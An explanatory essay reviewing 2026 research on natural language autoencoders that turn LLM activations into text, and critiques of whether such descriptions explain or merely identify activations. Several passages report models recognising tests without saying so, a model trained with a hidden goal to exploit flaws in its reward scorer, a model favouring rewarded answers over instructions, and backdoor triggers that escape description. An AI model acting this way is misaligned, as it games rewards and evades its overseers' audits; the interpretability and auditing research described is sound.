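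A wrong label can pass the test. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "Paris" and the label is "French cities". If the new passages mention no other French city, the label gets a perfect score. A passage that mentions another one, such as Lyon, would expose the mistake. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that tends to occur with it.

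Even a correct label usually describes only when a feature is active. Someone who saw the inputs that activate neuron A in the distance network might label it "the first number is larger". This label is correct but omits that A holds the size of the difference and that the output adds A to B.

### Turning an activation into text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with English. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in its prompt where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from,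 followed by a final linear step.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next in each text. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation, so at this stage it is imitating another model's guess about what the network is doing. The reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

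The second stage trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor without summaries. The verbalizer describes an activation h, and the reconstructor turns the description into a rebuilt activation ĥ. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is smaller, and the reconstructor learns to reduce the same distance. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start, because gibberish that the reconstructor could decode would otherwise earn just as much reward as readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

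The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

If the average error is 0.08 and the average distance from the mean is 0.4, the fraction is 0.8. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

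Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned "Russian" long before the model wrote any Russian, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the words about rabbits in the description to words about mice and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

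The researchers also used the descriptions to detect when the model recognises a test without mentioning it. They described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. In a sample of ordinary coding sessions, they flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations.

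### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that the training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whereas an explanation has to state what the activation does. In one of their examples, a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the score. If the second part did change the score, it would be because it moved the rebuilt activation closer to the original or further from it, whether or not it was true.

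Modular addition is an extreme case. Suppose an activation is described only as "the inputs are 60 and 70". A reconstructor that contains the network's early layers could, in principle, run them on 60 and 70 and rebuild the activation exactly. The description would get a perfect score without explaining how the network adds.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested single claims by deleting them. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which fits the view that the score rewards closeness rather than truth. All of these claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what an activation does.

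The editing experiments are stronger evidence because they change the model's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 was instructed to give an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of the model's underlying belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but note that a stored copy of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way as a belief.

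Their objection is right about the reconstruction score, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false. They suggest separating the two kinds of claim and using steering to test claims about what an activation does. Whether a model believes it is being tested is harder to check, since nobody has a record of its beliefs. The descriptions mention tests less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic, but an activation that only responded to how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

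### Telling a true description from a false one

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it, using one released autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstructor ranked the right description of an activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, the reconstructor ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, which is within the range expected from guessing.

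The test counted the verbalizer's own descriptions as true, but these often contain errors, so some of the "true" claims may have been false. It also covered only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that these errors are very common. In descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different wrong names. The descriptions were still informative enough for a separate language model that saw only them to pick a text's real continuation out of ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

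Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstructions improved.

They also found that some true information earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. If the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. The same guess also averages 2 without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for narrowing down the possibilities.

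Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the description. If the copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps by favoring "right". Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but the reward still doesn't require a claim to be true.

### Checking claims and training the model to be readable

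In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) checked claims by replacing each with a false alternative, such as a different date, and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. On a released autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter model, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the subject, so many of the details may not be in the activation.

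A false claim can also help the reconstruction. If a verbalizer always writes "key" when a story mentions a lamp, its reconstructor can learn that "key" means lamp. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes in which every fact was known, and such private codes appeared in all five runs. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored the false words but still used the true ones. Released autoencoders show little sign of these codes. When Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword the descriptions, the rebuilt activations hardly changed.

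Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study. During its training, linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from one of its layers, and the model learns to reduce

(its usual prediction error) + w × (the classifiers' error),

where w sets how much the classifiers count. In the artificial scenarios, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On the small language model Pythia-160M they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, though this was close to zero without the extra training. A separate probe could rank true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training.

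This makes some claims checkable, but someone has to choose the facts in advance, as with ordinary probes. If a probe can read a fact reliably, we may not need a sentence that states it.

### Words that aren't in the text

Another objection is that a verbalizer may only be restating the text that the model has read. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without using it. They gave the same prompts to models whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". None of the prompts contained these words, and the verbalizers had learned only from the original models, which had no secret word. The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the tokens, and another model's at 2.8% at most. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come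 from the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, without planting a secret. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

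They also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. To check whether the last mark had caused an error, they removed it and asked the question again. They then used another model to predict, from a description alone, whether the mark had caused the error. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of their changes to the method raised it, although most of their other measures improved. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

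These results support the distinction Šekrst and Geld make. The autoencoder can find a hidden word, which is a real discovery about the model. It is much less clear that the autoencoder can identify what caused an answer.

### What ordinary language can express

Language is good at naming concepts that people and the network share, such as "snow" or "Russian". Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, showed that the names can follow simple arithmetic on activations. When they combined activations in the pattern "king − man + woman", a verbalizer's description of the result named the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They also subtracted an original model's activations from those of copies that each had a secret word, and the description of the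 difference revealed the word for most copies.

Language is less exact about quantities. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has written 42 characters of a 50-character line, "the line is nearly full" is true, but we can't tell from this that "tin" will fit and "aluminum" won't. We can add that "aluminum" needs nine characters, including the space before it, and only eight remain, but then we are using arithmetic to explain it.

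Operations are even harder to describe in ordinary language. "The network adds by going round a circle" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms, and stating exactly how their scores differ requires a formula. "Pizza" is now a convenient name for the second procedure, but only for readers who have already seen the mathematics.

Natural language autoencoders have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't currently reveal the geometry of activations, how they combine across layers, or which algorithm a model runs. Bazzani and Mossing checked whether descriptions named a plausible technique when Qwen3-8B solved a mathematics problem without writing out any steps. The descriptions named one more often early in training, then less often as the reconstructions kept improving. Naming a technique may help a reader more than it helps reconstruct an activation.

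### States that may not fit into words

The fraction of variance explained doesn't measure how much of a model's computation we can put into words. If it is 0.7, the unexplained 30% might hardly affect the output, or it might contain the one number that determines the answer. The explained 70% may come mostly from the general subject of the text.

Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description can omit information because it isn't in the activation, doesn't help the reconstruction, or is something the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report. The information may also be at another layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned those flaws, but descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the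 way through mentioned some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without the reason for them.

A model may be unable to put some of its internal states into words. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a certain trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They say it is unclear how much this limits their method, and that it hasn't obviously been a problem in their audits so far. But auditors of an ordinary model have no complete list of what the descriptions should mention, so they could miss such a state without noticing.
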